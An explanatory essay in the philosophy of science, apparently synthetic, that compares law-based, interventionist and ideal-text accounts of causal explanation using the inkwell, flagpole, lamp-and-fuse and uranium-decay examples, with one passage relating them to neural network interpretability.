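# Whether causal explanations require counterfactuals that the explainer can access

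## What do the law-based and interventionist accounts say an explanation is?

Philosophers of science have long tried to say what a person has to state to explain why something happened. Much of the modern debate uses everyday cases. In one, a man reaches for a dictionary, his knee hits the desk, the inkwell tips over and the ink ruins the carpet. When someone asks about the stain, he answers that he knocked the desk with his knee. Most people would accept that as a perfectly good explanation. Yet he can't state a law that connects such knocks with such spills, and he may never have considered what a softer knock would have done.

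The philosopher Michael Scriven devised the case as an objection to Carl Hempel, who held that explanations of events rest on laws of nature. Hempel quoted it in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) and replied that the speaker tacitly claims that some law covers the spill. Defenders of the theory seldom replied that it covered only scientific explanations, because they assumed that everyday and scientific explanations share a structure that one theory should capture. They did exclude explanations of what a word means or how to bake a pie, since giving these is a different activity from explaining why something happened.

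### Explanation by laws

Hempel's theory is the deductive-nomological (DN) account, where "nomological" means roughly "lawful". Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, divided an explanation into two parts. The explanandum is the sentence that describes what is to be explained. The explanans is the set of sentences offered to explain it, and it normally contains both particular facts (C₁, C₂, …) and general laws (L₁, L₂, …). A sound explanation meets four conditions:

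1. The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
2. The explanans contains general laws, and the derivation fails without them.
3. Experiment or observation could, at least in principle, test the explanans.
4. The sentences of the explanans are true.

The second condition matters most. Without it, one could "explain" why some soap bubbles expanded by deducing this from the fact that they first expanded and then receded, which is a valid deduction but explains nothing. The third condition adds little, since an explanans that entails an observable event already has testable content. The fourth is stricter than it may look, because it requires the explanans to be true, not just well supported by evidence.

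An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* meets all four. One can deduce where Mars will be at a later time from the masses, present positions and velocities of the Sun and Mars, together with Newton's laws of motion and his law of gravity. Anyone who follows the deduction sees why Mars had to be there. Hempel thought that understanding an event meant seeing from such an argument that it "was to be expected". He added an account for laws that give only probabilities, which requires the explanans to make the explanandum highly probable.

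It is harder to say what makes a general statement a law. Gases expand when heated at constant pressure, and every member of a certain school board in 1964 may have been bald, but only the first generalization could explain anything. Hempel adopted Nelson Goodman's test, which is that a law supports counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened if something had been different. The law about gases supports the claim that the oxygen in this cylinder would have expanded if someone had heated it at constant pressure. The fact about the school board gives no reason to think that another man would have been bald if he had been a member. Hempel did not treat the test as a definition of a law, because counterfactuals seemed to him to need explaining as much as laws did. Still, counterfactuals were present in the law-based account from early on.

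The best-known trouble for the DN account comes from a flagpole. Let the pole have height *h*, let the sun stand at angle *θ* above the horizon, and let the shadow on level ground have length *s*. Light travels in straight lines, so

*s* = *h* / tan *θ*.

With the sun at 45 degrees, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow, and the deduction explains the shadow's length. But the same equation can be rearranged as *h* = *s* tan *θ*, so one can also deduce from the shadow, the angle and the same law that the pole is ten metres tall. The premises are true, the law is essential and the deduction is valid, but the shadow does not explain why the pole has that height. Woodward, in *Explanation*, credits this example to Sylvain Bromberger. In a second example, from Wesley Salmon, a man takes birth control pills. No man who takes them becomes pregnant, so one can deduce that this man will not, but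 the pills are not the reason.

Salmon thought both deductions fail to explain because they leave out causes. The pole causes the shadow, not the reverse. This persuaded many philosophers. Both examples satisfy the DN conditions and still fail to explain, so they show that the conditions are not enough. They leave open whether every explanation needs a law as well as something else. The inkwell is a harder case for the view that a law is always needed.

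Like other empiricists of his time, Hempel wanted to analyse causation in terms of regularities, and he thought it did not help to explain one obscure notion by another. So he would not simply have added a requirement that the explanans cite a cause. An account that starts from causes therefore has to say something informative about what causes are.

### Explanation by interventions

James Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, holds that explanatory relationships are those that one could in principle use to change the outcome by changing something else. This view, called interventionism, describes relationships between variables. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as the height of a pole or whether a patient receives a drug.

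An intervention is a change to one variable that affects the outcome, if at all, only through that variable. Suppose researchers want to know whether a drug (*X*) causes recovery (*Y*), and they decide who receives it. If they give it mainly to healthier patients, their choice is correlated with another cause of recovery, so a difference between the groups is weak evidence that the drug works. If patients learn that they are getting the drug and the encouragement helps them recover, the researchers' choice affects recovery other than through the drug. Woodward's definition excludes both cases. The intervention must account for the whole change in *X*, it must affect *Y* only through *X*, and it must not be correlated with other causes of *Y*, apart from those on the path from the intervention through *X* to *Y*.

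A barometer illustrates the definition. Its reading falls before a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. If a random number generator chose the readings and we fixed the needle at each one, storms would occur just as before. The reading therefore does not explain the storm, even though it reliably predicts it. The same test works for the flagpole. Lengthening the pole lengthens its shadow, but using a second lamp to lengthen the shadow does not change the pole, so the pole's height explains the shadow's length and not the reverse.

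The account can apply even if nobody carries out an intervention. A natural process can count as an intervention if it has the right causal features. Woodward acknowledges that the definition uses causal words and so cannot reduce causation to something else. But he denies that it is viciously circular, because finding out whether *X* causes *Y* requires some prior knowledge of other causal relations, but not of whether *X* causes *Y*.

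An explanation on this view must do more than name a cause. According to Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, it must answer a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. His example is the electric field around a long, straight wire with charge spread evenly along it. With *λ* for the charge per unit of length, *r* for the distance from the wire and *ε*₀ for a constant of nature, the strength of the field is

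*E* = *λ* / (2π*ε*₀*r*).

The formula gives the field's actual strength and the strength it would have had under other conditions. For example, doubling the charge would double the field, and doubling the distance would halve it. The derivation, which starts from Coulomb's law of electrical force, can also be adapted to a wire bent into a circle or wound into a coil. Whether the wire is copper or iron makes no difference, so the explanation leaves out the metal. Woodward considers this kind of information, about how the outcome would differ under other conditions, both necessary and sufficient for explaining.

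The wire also satisfies Hempel's conditions, as Woodward points out. The two accounts disagree about what makes the derivation explanatory, and so about what could replace it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes one interventionist form of explanation in which the explanandum still follows from a generalisation and some particular facts, but the generalisation need not be a law. It need only hold under some interventions on the cause, a property Woodward calls invariance. For example, a spring pulls back in proportion to how far one stretches it, until it breaks. That rule is too limited to be a law of nature, but it explains the pull of an intact spring quite well.

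Two features of Woodward's account matter for a speaker who knows little. First, the phrase "in principle" means that the relationship only has to describe correctly what would happen under a manipulation, whether or not anyone could perform it. Woodward even allows physically impossible manipulations. This condition places no requirement on what the explainer knows. Second, in both papers Woodward concentrates on general or repeatable outcomes and puts off single events, such as the tipping of an inkwell. Single events raise further difficulties when a backup cause would have produced the same effect.

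### A lamp, a switch and a fuse

Counterfactuals become easier to handle with a structural causal model: a set of variables with equations that fix each one from its causes, together with a probability distribution over background factors that the model leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the equations with a gas grill. A lamp is simpler. Let *S* be 1 if the switch is on and 0 if it is off, let *F* be 1 if the fuse is intact and 0 if it has blown, and let *L* be 1 if the lamp is lit and 0 if it is dark. The equations are

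*S* = *U*₁
*F* = *U*₂
*L* = *S* × *F*

Here *U*₁ and *U*₂ stand for whatever determines the states of the switch and the fuse, such as people's habits and past surges of current. The third equation expresses the causal claim that the lamp needs both the switch and the fuse. The bulb and the mains supply are assumed to work.

Suppose the switch is on and the fuse has blown. Then *S* = 1, *F* = 0 and *L* = 1 × 0 = 0, so the lamp is dark. To find out what would have happened if a variable had taken a different value, we replace that variable's equation with the new value, leave the other equations unchanged and solve again.

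- If the fuse had been intact, the lamp would have been lit. Replace the second equation with *F* = 1, and *L* = 1 × 1 = 1.
- If the switch had been off, the lamp would still have been dark. Replace the first equation with *S* = 0, and *L* = 0 × 0 = 0.

So the blown fuse explains the darkness and the position of the switch does not, although the lamp generally depends on both. The procedure also shows which way the dependence runs. If someone lights the lamp by wiring it to a battery, *L* = 1 replaces the third equation, but the fuse remains blown.

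Probabilities enter through the background factors. If the switch is on half the time and the fuse is intact nine times in ten, independently of each other, the lamp is lit with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If someone turns the switch on, the probability rises to 0.9. If a particular lamp is dark with its switch on, the equations imply that its fuse has blown and that it would certainly have been lit with an intact fuse, which can't be inferred from either probability. The computer scientist Judea Pearl puts these three kinds of question on separate rungs of a "causal ladder". All of these answers depend on the equations, so someone who thought that the lamp needed only the switch would get wrong answers even if they calculated carefully.

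### What the explainer knows

The man with the inkwell has no equations or laws to cite. Whether this matters depends partly on what it means for a fact to be inaccessible to him. *Scientific Explanation*, an archived entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the supposed structure behind such explanations as "unknown or epistemically inaccessible" to the people who use them. Being unknown and being inaccessible are different conditions. A fact is accessible in the strong sense if the explainer knows it, and in the weak sense if the explainer could find it out by available means. A fact that is accessible in neither sense is hidden.

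The lamp's owner has just looked at the fuse and knows how the circuit works, so she knows that the lamp would have lit if the fuse had been intact. Her guest does not know this but could find out by putting in a new fuse. If the house burns down overnight before anyone has looked at the fuse, the fact may be hidden for good. Access also varies with time and person. Scriven remarked that a cave-man could explain the ink stain as confidently as anyone today. The relevant mechanics was hidden from the cave-man, while a modern speaker could look up much of it, and the two would give the same explanation in nearly the same words.

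An explanation can also have three distinct merits. It is correct if what it says is true and relevant to the outcome, warranted if the speaker has good grounds for it, and understood if someone grasps through it why the event happened. Hempel distinguished the first two. He called an explanation true if its explanans is true, and more or less strongly supported depending on the evidence. Hempel and Oppenheim gave a reason for putting truth first. If good evidence supports an explanation today and better evidence overturns it tomorrow, people say that it was never correct, not that it stopped being correct.

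An explanation can be correct, well supported or understood without being all three. A guest who guesses that a fuse has blown may be right without having good grounds. An owner whose fuse has blown every night this week has good grounds for blaming it again, but will be wrong if tonight the bulb has failed. An electrician's report may be correct and well supported, yet a reader who has never heard of fuses may still not understand why the lamp is dark. When someone objects that an explanation depends on facts its user cannot access, it therefore matters which merit the objection concerns. A blown fuse darkens the lamp whether or not anyone knows about it, so the explanation can still be correct, but the user's grounds and understanding may depend on access to those facts.

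The same distinctions apply to artificial neural networks, the systems behind today's language models. A network is a long calculation that uses weights, which are numbers set during training and normally fixed during use. Given some text, the network combines it with the weights to compute many intermediate numbers, called activations, and then a probability for every word or fragment of a word that might come next. A separate step, often a random draw, picks one. So "why did the model write 'Paris'?" may mean either why "Paris" had a high probability or why the draw fell on it, and even when the first can be explained, the second may be a matter of chance. An interpretability claim is about how the network's internal workings produce its output. One such claim is that certain activations encode which country the text is about, and that "Paris" was probable because they encoded France. This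 explanation includes a counterfactual, since replacing those activations with the ones for Italy should make "Rome" more probable. Anyone who has the weights can run the calculation and read every number in it, which is far more than the man at the desk could say about his inkwell, but they may still not know which numbers explain the word.

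## Can laws that nobody knows explain anything?

Michael Scriven used the example of a spilled inkwell to argue that people can be certain of an explanation without knowing any law behind it. If asked to support his explanation with a general truth, the man at the desk could say that knocking a desk hard enough will spill an inkwell that is not too secure. But "hard enough" here means little more than "hard enough to spill it". In the passage that Hempel quotes, Scriven set the challenge of replacing that phrase with something definite while keeping the universal statement true. He thought that the man could not do this and that physics would not help. He wrote that the explanation had become "not one whit more certain" since the discovery of the laws of elasticity and inertia.

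Hempel answered by comparing the explanation with a mere story. A knee hit the desk, a bottle tipped over and ink ran onto the carpet. All of that could be true even if the cat had pushed the bottle. Saying that the knock caused the stain adds a further claim. Hempel took this claim to be that events like the knock, in circumstances like these, generally have effects like the stain. People leave it out because they take it for granted. They usually want to know which of several familiar things happened, since a cat or a curtain in the breeze could also have tipped the bottle.

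Hempel also questioned the cave-man's certainty. A cave-man who assumed that any opaque liquid stains any cloth would wrongly expect a stain from mercury, or from ink on a specially treated fabric. If his explanation rested on that assumption, it would have a false premise. But Scriven's case doesn't require such a broad assumption, since the cave-man could think only that this sort of ink stains this sort of carpet, and he would be right.

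Hempel's argument about skill is better. Scriven had said that people learn to identify causes and that some are better at it than others. Hempel agreed, and compared this skill to that of a gardener who can judge the area of a round bed by eye but cannot define the area of a circle. The definition is still relevant to whether the gardener has judged correctly. Similarly, a mechanic may be good at finding out why cars break down without knowing any law that covers the case, or even believing that there is one.

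### A disguised argument or a sketch

It is less clear how much of the law Hempel thought the man at the desk was claiming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds two answers in his work. On one of them, the man's sentence is a DN argument in disguise. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

- Whenever a knee hits a desk with an inkwell on it, and conditions *K* hold, the inkwell tips over.
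- A knee hit this desk, which had an inkwell on it, and conditions *K* held.
- So the inkwell tipped over.

*K* stands for whatever else matters, such as the force of the knock. On the other answer, the sentence is only a sketch of the full argument. The man has not claimed that whole argument, even tacitly, but it is the standard for judging what he did say. Hempel compared such a causal claim to a note saying that a treasure is hidden somewhere, which becomes more useful as someone narrows down the place.

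The disguise reading suits some explanations. When someone says that butter melted because it went into a hot pan, listeners can fill in the rest, and Hempel called such gaps harmless. But the man at the desk cannot fill in *K*, and he might not recognise it if a physicist showed it to him, so it is hard to see in what sense he has already claimed it. Nor does anything he says settle which argument is the hidden one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the spill could be derived from a law about knees and inkwells, from the classical mechanics of collisions and liquids, or from quantum mechanics.

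The sketch reading avoids this problem because it does not attribute the full argument to the man. Later philosophers took it up, including Peter Railton, who held that ordinary explanations convey part of an "ideal explanatory text". But its defenders need a reason to treat the full argument as the standard. Deriving an economic event from the physics of everything involved would be impossible to compute, and the derivation would be full of irrelevant detail. Including more of that derivation may not improve an economist's explanation.

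### A law with one case

William Dray (1957), in *The Doctrine of Implicit Law*, moved the dispute to history, where people often explain events but seldom state laws. He imagined a historian who writes that Louis XIV died unpopular because his policies harmed France, and a logician who wants to show that this explanation relies on a law. The logician first suggests the law that rulers who harm their subjects' interests become unpopular. The historian can reject that law, since some such rulers might escape unpopularity, and still stand by his explanation.

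The logician could weaken the law to the claim that such rulers *usually* become unpopular. But that would still be true if Louis had stayed popular, so Dray doubted that it could explain why he did not. Or the logician could keep the law strict and say that the explanation only suggests it. Then the law could turn out to be false without undermining the explanation, so the explanation did not require it.

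The logician does better by adding detail. The law now covers rulers who start foreign wars, persecute religious minorities, keep a parasitic court and fail to distract the public with bread and circuses. Whenever the historian thinks of an exception, the logician adds a condition to exclude it, until the historian can no longer reasonably object. By then, however, the law may fit only Louis's case. Dray thought it misleading to call this an empirical law, because the ordinary notion of such a law has other cases "built right into it". In his view, the historian is committed only to reasoning the same way if another such case turns up.

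Hempel saw no difference between holding that it is always valid to infer *q* from *p* and holding that whenever *p* is true, *q* is true. He also thought that a law could have a single instance, provided that it did more than restate the case. "Anyone exactly like Hitler, in exactly his circumstances, decides to invade Russia" fails this test because only Hitler is exactly like Hitler. He added that most explanations draw on several broader laws, each with many instances. In an earlier example of his, which Dray quotes, a car radiator cracks on a cold night. The explanation uses laws about when water freezes and how its pressure changes, rather than a law about cracking radiators, together with facts about this radiator, such as that it was full and tightly closed.

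Hempel seems right about the logic, but Dray's argument also concerned evidence, and that part is harder to answer. Physicists can test the laws about water on any number of other samples. If a law about unpopular kings has only one known instance, the evidence for the law is the same as the evidence for the explanation, so learning the law would give a historian no new reason to believe his explanation.

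### The objection from understanding

James Woodward's objection works even if we grant Hempel his laws. It concerns what a law could do for someone who does not know it. Woodward (1986), in *Are Singular Causal Explanations Implicit Covering-Law Explanations?*, argued that claims such as "the short circuit caused the fire" explain without even tacitly giving information about laws. He returned to the subject in his book *Making Things Happen* (2003), and his archived entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the objection from understanding most directly. It has three premises and a conclusion:

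1. An explanation gives its users understanding, and whatever gives them understanding is what makes it an explanation.
2. Only something that users can know or grasp can give them understanding.
3. Most users of the inkwell sentence cannot grasp the DN argument that supposedly lies behind it.
4. So the DN argument is not what makes the sentence an explanation.

The conclusion follows, so Hempel's defenders have to reject a premise. Premise 2 is probably the hardest to reject. It is difficult to see how an argument could help someone understand a stain if it played no part in their thinking, whereas vitamin C prevents scurvy even in people who have never heard of it. "Grasp" has to mean access in the strong sense, where the user already knows the relevant facts, because learning the mechanics of collisions next month would not help a modern speaker understand the stain today.

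Premise 3 gets initial support from Woodward, who says that many users of the sentence have no notion of a law of nature or of a deductively valid argument, so they cannot even suspect that there is a DN argument behind it. Hempel could reply that they know the relevant regularities in a rough, unspoken way, as does a child who moves a full glass away from the edge of a table. Woodward remarks that Hempel never made clear how much a speaker must know, and takes him to have assumed that speakers need to know enough to start building a rough version of the full argument. But what the child knows is close to Scriven's "hard enough" generalisation, and no one can deduce a spill from that without filling in *K*. Such rough knowledge may well explain why people find the inkwell sentence illuminating. If so, their understanding comes from the rough generalisation, not from the strict law.

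Hempel could also reject premise 1. He distinguished explaining something to a particular person, which depends on what that person knows, from explanation in a logical sense, which doesn't depend on anyone in particular. He compared the logical sense to a mathematical proof, which can be sound even if a beginner cannot follow it. In one of his examples, a man's house became cold whenever he watched television in winter. The television stood directly under the thermostat and warmed it, which turned the heating off. Hempel thought this fact could satisfy the man even if he did not know how thermostats work, and that the laws still mattered to why the fact was relevant.

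This reply keeps the laws. But the man with the television may be satisfied without seeing from any law that the cold was to be expected. If so, he has gained a kind of understanding that the DN account does not describe.

### Some law or other

The philosopher Donald Davidson held that if one event causes another, some strict law covers the two events, but a speaker can make the causal claim without knowing which law it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* explains that the law need not use the same terms as the claim. "What happened at four o'clock caused the thing she is angry about" may be a true description of the accident with the inkwell, although no law connects things that happen at four o'clock with things that make people angry. The law would have to describe the same two events in other terms, probably those of physics. Davidson needed this flexibility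 in *Mental Events* because he held that mental events have physical causes and effects but that no strict laws connect the mental with the physical.

This would reply to Woodward by rejecting premise 3, since the user would need to grasp only that there is some law or other, rather than a DN argument. A cave-man with no notion of a law could not grasp even that. People who do have the notion would gain very little understanding from it, because the same thought accompanies every causal claim. Suppose a lamp goes dark because its fuse has blown. One person blames the fuse and another the bulb, and both believe that some law covers the case. Only the first understands why the lamp is dark, and their shared belief about laws cannot account for the difference.

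Davidson is probably better read as describing what has to be the case for a causal claim to be true. On that reading, he need not reject any of the premises. But then he gives Hempel less help than he may seem to, because nobody can use a law in an unknown vocabulary to deduce that the carpet is stained, under that description. Woodward found a similar tension within Davidson's position, and was puzzled that Davidson still regarded causal explanation as implicitly deductive.

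There is also the question of why anyone should believe that the law exists. Woodward (1990), in *Supervenience and Singular Causal Statements*, considers a sick patient who takes a drug that sometimes works, but who might also recover without it. To put invented numbers on this, let the drug cure a patient with probability 0.6, and let patients recover on their own with probability 0.2, independently of the drug. A treated patient then recovers with probability

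0.6 + 0.2 − (0.6 × 0.2) = 0.68.

Suppose this patient recovers. The two probabilities are the same whether or not the drug cured him, and either way he took it and got better. So these laws and facts do not determine whether the drug cured him. A further law, perhaps about the timing of recoveries, might determine this, and Woodward concedes that he has not ruled this out. But if the truth of a causal claim depends on some further causal fact about the patient, that fact may be enough to make the claim true without a law.

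Woodward adds that people usually establish what caused an event by listing the possible causes and eliminating all but one, which does not require a law linking the remaining cause to the effect. He does not think any of this proves Davidson wrong, but he thinks it makes the belief in a law behind every causal claim look "gratuitous and unmotivated". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism*, John McDowell similarly suggested that the principle was in effect a "fourth dogma" of empiricism, with no rationale in Davidson's system apart from the wish to justify materialism.

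### Laws as support

Scriven gave laws a more modest role than Hempel or Davidson did. He called them "role-justifying grounds", meaning that one might cite them if someone doubted that a knock could have caused the stain. On his view, they are not part of the explanation of why the carpet is stained. This view is compatible with all of Woodward's premises and with the conclusion. Scriven also denied that a speaker always needs such grounds, since other evidence can make an explanation certain.

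Hempel objected that the distinction between explanations and their justifications was arbitrary. Someone who says that an ice cube melted because it was floating in water at room temperature leaves out the laws, but also leaves out particular facts, such as that the water stayed at about that temperature for long enough. Those facts support the explanation too, so Hempel saw no reason to count only laws as grounds. *Explanations and their Justifications* (1961), a reply to the paper in which Scriven presented the inkwell case, also argued that the distinction could not be used against Hempel's account.

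The ice cube example shows that Scriven drew the line between an explanation and the grounds for it in the wrong place, if he meant it to separate laws from particular facts. But there is still a line to draw. A lamp's owner may see a broken wire in the fuse and conclude that the fuse has blown, but her seeing the wire is no part of why the lamp is dark. Hempel himself distinguished the content of a causal claim from the evidence for it. He noted that the evidence linking smoking to lung cancer was statistical and that nobody could yet state the causal laws involved, but he thought the evidence still lent support to the claim that there were such laws.

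Hempel and Scriven agreed that people can have good grounds for a causal claim without being able to state a law, but they disagreed about what such a claim means. Hempel thought that even the way people test these claims supported his view, since a doctor who credits a treatment with a patient's recovery needs similar results in similar patients to rule out coincidence. That is a reason to look for regularities, but they need not be strict laws. Hempel's stronger complaint was that Scriven never said what "because" adds to a mere sequence of events. Woodward answers that it adds a counterfactual, roughly that if the short circuit had not occurred, there would have been no fire.

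### Truth and the right to assert

In a note to his 1986 paper, Woodward concedes a point that limits his objection. Even if a causal claim is true only when some law holds, he writes, a speaker can be warranted in making the claim without knowing the law. What makes a sentence true can differ from what entitles someone to assert it. He gives words for natural kinds as a familiar example. People were entitled to call what came out of a well "water" before anyone had heard of hydrogen and oxygen, even though many philosophers hold that whether it was water depended on its chemical composition.

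The man at the desk may be in the same position. He felt his knee hit the desk, he saw the bottle go over, and there was no cat in the room. These are good grounds for his explanation, even though its truth may depend on a law he has never heard of. So his ignorance of the law does not show that his explanation is unwarranted, or that the law is irrelevant to whether it is correct.

The objection about understanding remains, however. The man at the desk knows no law that would show him the stain was to be expected. So either he does not understand why the carpet is stained, which is hard to believe, or people can understand events in a way Hempel did not describe. Making the law a condition for the truth of the explanation does not help, since the man still does not know the law.

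Scriven thought that explanations often work without showing that an event was to be expected. Paresis, a brain disease, occurs only in people who have had syphilis, but most people with syphilis never develop it. Scriven held that a patient's earlier syphilis explains his paresis, although nobody could have predicted it. Hempel replied that one might as well explain why a man won a lottery by saying that he had bought a ticket. Both have a point, because syphilis explains why this patient has paresis when someone who never had syphilis does not, but not why he has it when most other people with syphilis do not.

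Step 4 of Woodward's argument therefore needs a narrower reading. "What makes the sentence an explanation" could mean what makes it correct or what enables people to understand the event, and the premises support the conclusion only in the second sense. If there is a strict law about smoking and cancer, a doctor in 1965 who blamed a patient's cancer on cigarettes may have been right partly because of that law. But nobody knew the law, so it did not help the patient understand his illness.

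## Can an explanation work by giving partial information about a complete one?

A smoker whose doctor told him in 1965 that cigarettes had caused his cancer learned something about how he became ill, even though nobody could have told him the whole story. Several philosophers have built accounts of explanation on this idea. They hold that an everyday explanation can succeed by giving a true part of a much longer story, even if the person giving it doesn't know the rest.

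Peter Railton developed a detailed version of this view in *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (1981). He agreed with Hempel that science looks for laws, but denied that every successful explanation must state a law or tacitly assert that there is one. He put the laws in what he called the ideal explanatory text. For an event with causes, this text covers every cause and every link between causes at every level of description, along with the laws and mechanisms behind each link and a derivation of those laws from deeper theory. The text for the ink stain would include the knee, the forces on the bottle and the physics of the particles in both. The text is infinite if time has no beginning or is infinitely divisible.

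Railton developed the idea for events that happen by chance, where the central part of the text is short. Suppose a nucleus of uranium-238 decays during an interval of length *t*. Physics gives every such nucleus, if no outside radiation disturbs it, the same probability of decaying in that time:

*P* = 1 − e^(−*λt*)

Here *λ* is a constant for uranium-238, and 1/*λ* is the average life of a nucleus, which Railton puts at 6.5 billion years, so the probability of decay within one year is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The ideal text derives this law from quantum mechanics, deduces the probability for this nucleus, and adds that the nucleus did decay. That last statement does not follow from the others, but Railton thought the text was complete because there is no further reason why this nucleus decayed and its neighbour did not.

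The explanations people give vary in how much of the ideal text they convey. For Railton, a statement carries explanatory information if it would reduce uncertainty about the ideal text for someone who understood the text's terms but did not know its contents. "Because the rock contains uranium" explains why a Geiger counter is clicking, but it supplies only one detail of a long text. Railton gives a higher rank to an explanation of why a healthy milkweed plant survived a dose of weedkiller. The dose lowered the plant's chance of surviving the next day from 0.9999 to 0.05. Saying that the plant had a 0.05 chance and was lucky identifies an important factor and gives an exact probability.

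Explanatory information can also concern what would have happened otherwise. If a historian's account implies that a world war would have broken out even without the bomb in Sarajevo, it gives us information about the war's causes. Railton held that a statement carries explanatory information to the extent that it correctly answers questions about the ideal text, "whether we know it or not". So Scriven's cave-man could explain an ink stain without knowing of the text his remark was about.

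### Causal histories and ideal derivations

In *Causal Explanation*, David Lewis (1986) gave a similar but simpler account, in which explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. The causes of a car crash may include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. Each has its own causes, going back to such things as the birth of the driver's grandmother. An explainer can name one of these causes, trace a chain of them, or say only what kind of process was involved.

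The information can even be negative. If a CIA agent was in the room when a foreign leader dropped dead, "just coincidence" explains the agent's presence by ruling out a plot. Lewis also found a little information in the joke about the doctor who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". The doctor at least rules out the possibility that opium is inert and its sellers secretly give each patient a real sleeping drug.

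Hempel compared an incomplete causal claim to a note about hidden treasure. Lewis thought this wrongly implied that someone without a complete DN argument had no treasure yet. He compared explanatory information instead to coins scattered across the seabed by a shipwreck. Nobody will find them all, but each coin is worth having and may show where to look for others. A complete DN argument is only one handful, and may not contain the coins the searcher most wants. Lewis added that our ancestors knew a great deal about what caused what, even though they may seldom have got a law quite right.

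Railton's structure consists of arguments that contain laws, whereas Lewis's consists of events connected by causal dependence. Lewis analysed this dependence counterfactually (roughly, the second event would not have happened without the first), but he did not want his account of explanation to rely on that analysis. He doubted that anyone could settle whether laws are part of explanatory information, since in practice people cannot learn about causes without learning about laws, or the reverse. But the difference between the two structures matters for a speaker who knows no laws. If she correctly names a cause, she already knows a fact of the kind that makes up Lewis's whole history, but she may know nothing of the deductions that form the "backbone" of Railton's text.

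Philip Kitcher also distinguished what people say from what he called "the ideal underlying explanation" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He thought that science explains by deriving many facts from a few patterns of argument. Newtonian physicists, for example, use one pattern for planets, tides and pendulums: they identify the forces, apply the laws of motion and calculate the result. An ideal derivation follows a pattern from the set that best unifies what we know. Unlike Railton's text, it need not include everything. But to know that a derivation is ideal, one would have to compare ways of organising a whole body of knowledge, and the man at the desk is even less likely to have that comparison in mind than a law about inkwells.

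### When almost any truth explains

Railton saw that his definition lets in too much. Under it, "The ideal text contains more than a hundred English words" counts as explaining the uranium decay, because it is true of the decay and rules out some possible texts. Railton declined to require that the information concern the text's content rather than its form, because learning that a decay happened by chance is explanatory and also concerns form. He instead tolerated the remark about length and put it at the very bottom of the continuum.

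Knowing the exact word count of Railton's ideal explanatory text would rule out far more candidate texts than knowing that it has "more than a hundred" words, but would explain the decay no better. So it is not clear that facts about the text's length would always rank as barely explanatory. Railton admitted that he had no adequate theory of the kind of information he was using. Lewis's account avoids this example because a causal history contains no words.

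Both accounts have trouble with correlations. If *X* and *Y* are correlated, and not by coincidence, then *X* causes *Y*, *Y* causes *X*, or they have a common cause. Learning of the correlation therefore reduces uncertainty about both the ideal text and the causal history. But most people deny that a correlation explains anything by itself. Workers in cotton mills often get brown lung disease, and Railton thought that a correlation between the disease and cotton fibre in the air could help to explain this. The correlation identifies the right substance, but only because the fibre causes the disease. A falling barometer is also correlated with storms, but someone who asks why there was a storm wants to know which of the three possibilities holds.

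The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if an event has no causes, saying so should count as a perfect explanation, because there is nothing more to tell. Lewis accepted something close to this. In one of his examples, a star stops collapsing because physics allows no more collapsed state. He took the explanation to be that nothing caused it to stop, apart from whatever caused the collapse. But the example seems illuminating because of the physical principle that rules out further collapse. Someone told only that nothing caused the star to stop collapsing would probably be as puzzled as before.

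These cases suggest that the amount of uncertainty a statement removes is a poor measure of how well it explains. The failed explanations leave out what the outcome depended on.

Hempel's account left it unclear which of several hidden arguments the inkwell sentence stood for. Railton answers that a single ideal text contains all the levels, from the movement of a knee to quantum mechanics. A sentence can give information about several levels, just as "Paris is north of Lyon" gives some information about every map of France, whatever its scale. But nobody would conclude that the speaker's knowledge of geography comes from a map she has never seen. Similarly, the existence of an ideal text does not show that the text is what makes the inkwell sentence illuminating to the man who says it.

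### Physics as a standard for economics

Suppose a frost kills coffee plants in Brazil and the price of coffee rises. An economist explains that supply fell while people wanted as much coffee as before. The ideal text also contains the physics of every particle in the plants, the ships, the buyers and the sellers. Nearly all of this is irrelevant to the price, and a reader who worked through it might not notice that the price would have risen just as much if a fungus had killed the same plants.

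Railton has part of an answer. Since the ideal text covers all levels, it contains the economist's account as well as the physicist's, and it can include the fact about the fungus. He also denied that scientists aim to write whole texts. In his view, they aim to be able to supply any part on request, with chemists, geologists and historians each working on different parts. This is a reasonable ambition for science as a whole, but it does not give us a standard for a single explanation, because we don't judge an explanation by how much of the ideal text it contains.

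Yet Railton's continuum does seem to judge explanations that way, since adding facts about particles to the economist's account would give more information about the text. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) cites Railton's account as one that makes sense of high-level explanations but always ranks them below microphysical ones. She contrasts it with Michael Strevens's account, on which some high-level explanations are better than microphysical ones.

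### Black boxes

Strevens (2008), in *Depth*, holds that leaving things out can improve a causal explanation, because a good one omits details that affect only how an event happens and not whether it happens. One starts with a detailed causal model that entails the event and makes it as abstract as possible while preserving that entailment. For the inkwell, the first model might include the colour of the man's trousers and the exact force of the knock. Abstraction removes the trousers and replaces the exact force with the range of forces great enough to tip this inkwell. Scriven's "hard enough" is therefore close to the right level of detail, although the model needs the range itself and not just the phrase.

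This procedure needs a limit. "Either a knee knocked the desk or a cat pushed the bottle" is more abstract than "a knee knocked the desk", and with suitable details it would still entail the spill. To exclude such combinations, Strevens requires the processes that a model covers to form a continuous range at the level of fundamental physics. But this requirement also excludes much of biology, because biologists group animals such as spiders and sharks together as predators even though they catch their prey in physically very different ways.

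Strevens handles such cases by letting explanations rely on a framework, a background that the explainer takes as given. Angela Potochnik (2011), in *Explanation and Understanding*, illustrates this with a man who is given an antidote and survives a poisoning. If we ask why he survived, given that someone had poisoned him, the antidote made the difference and the poisoning is part of the framework. A framework can also contain a black box, a mechanism that the explainer describes only by what it does.

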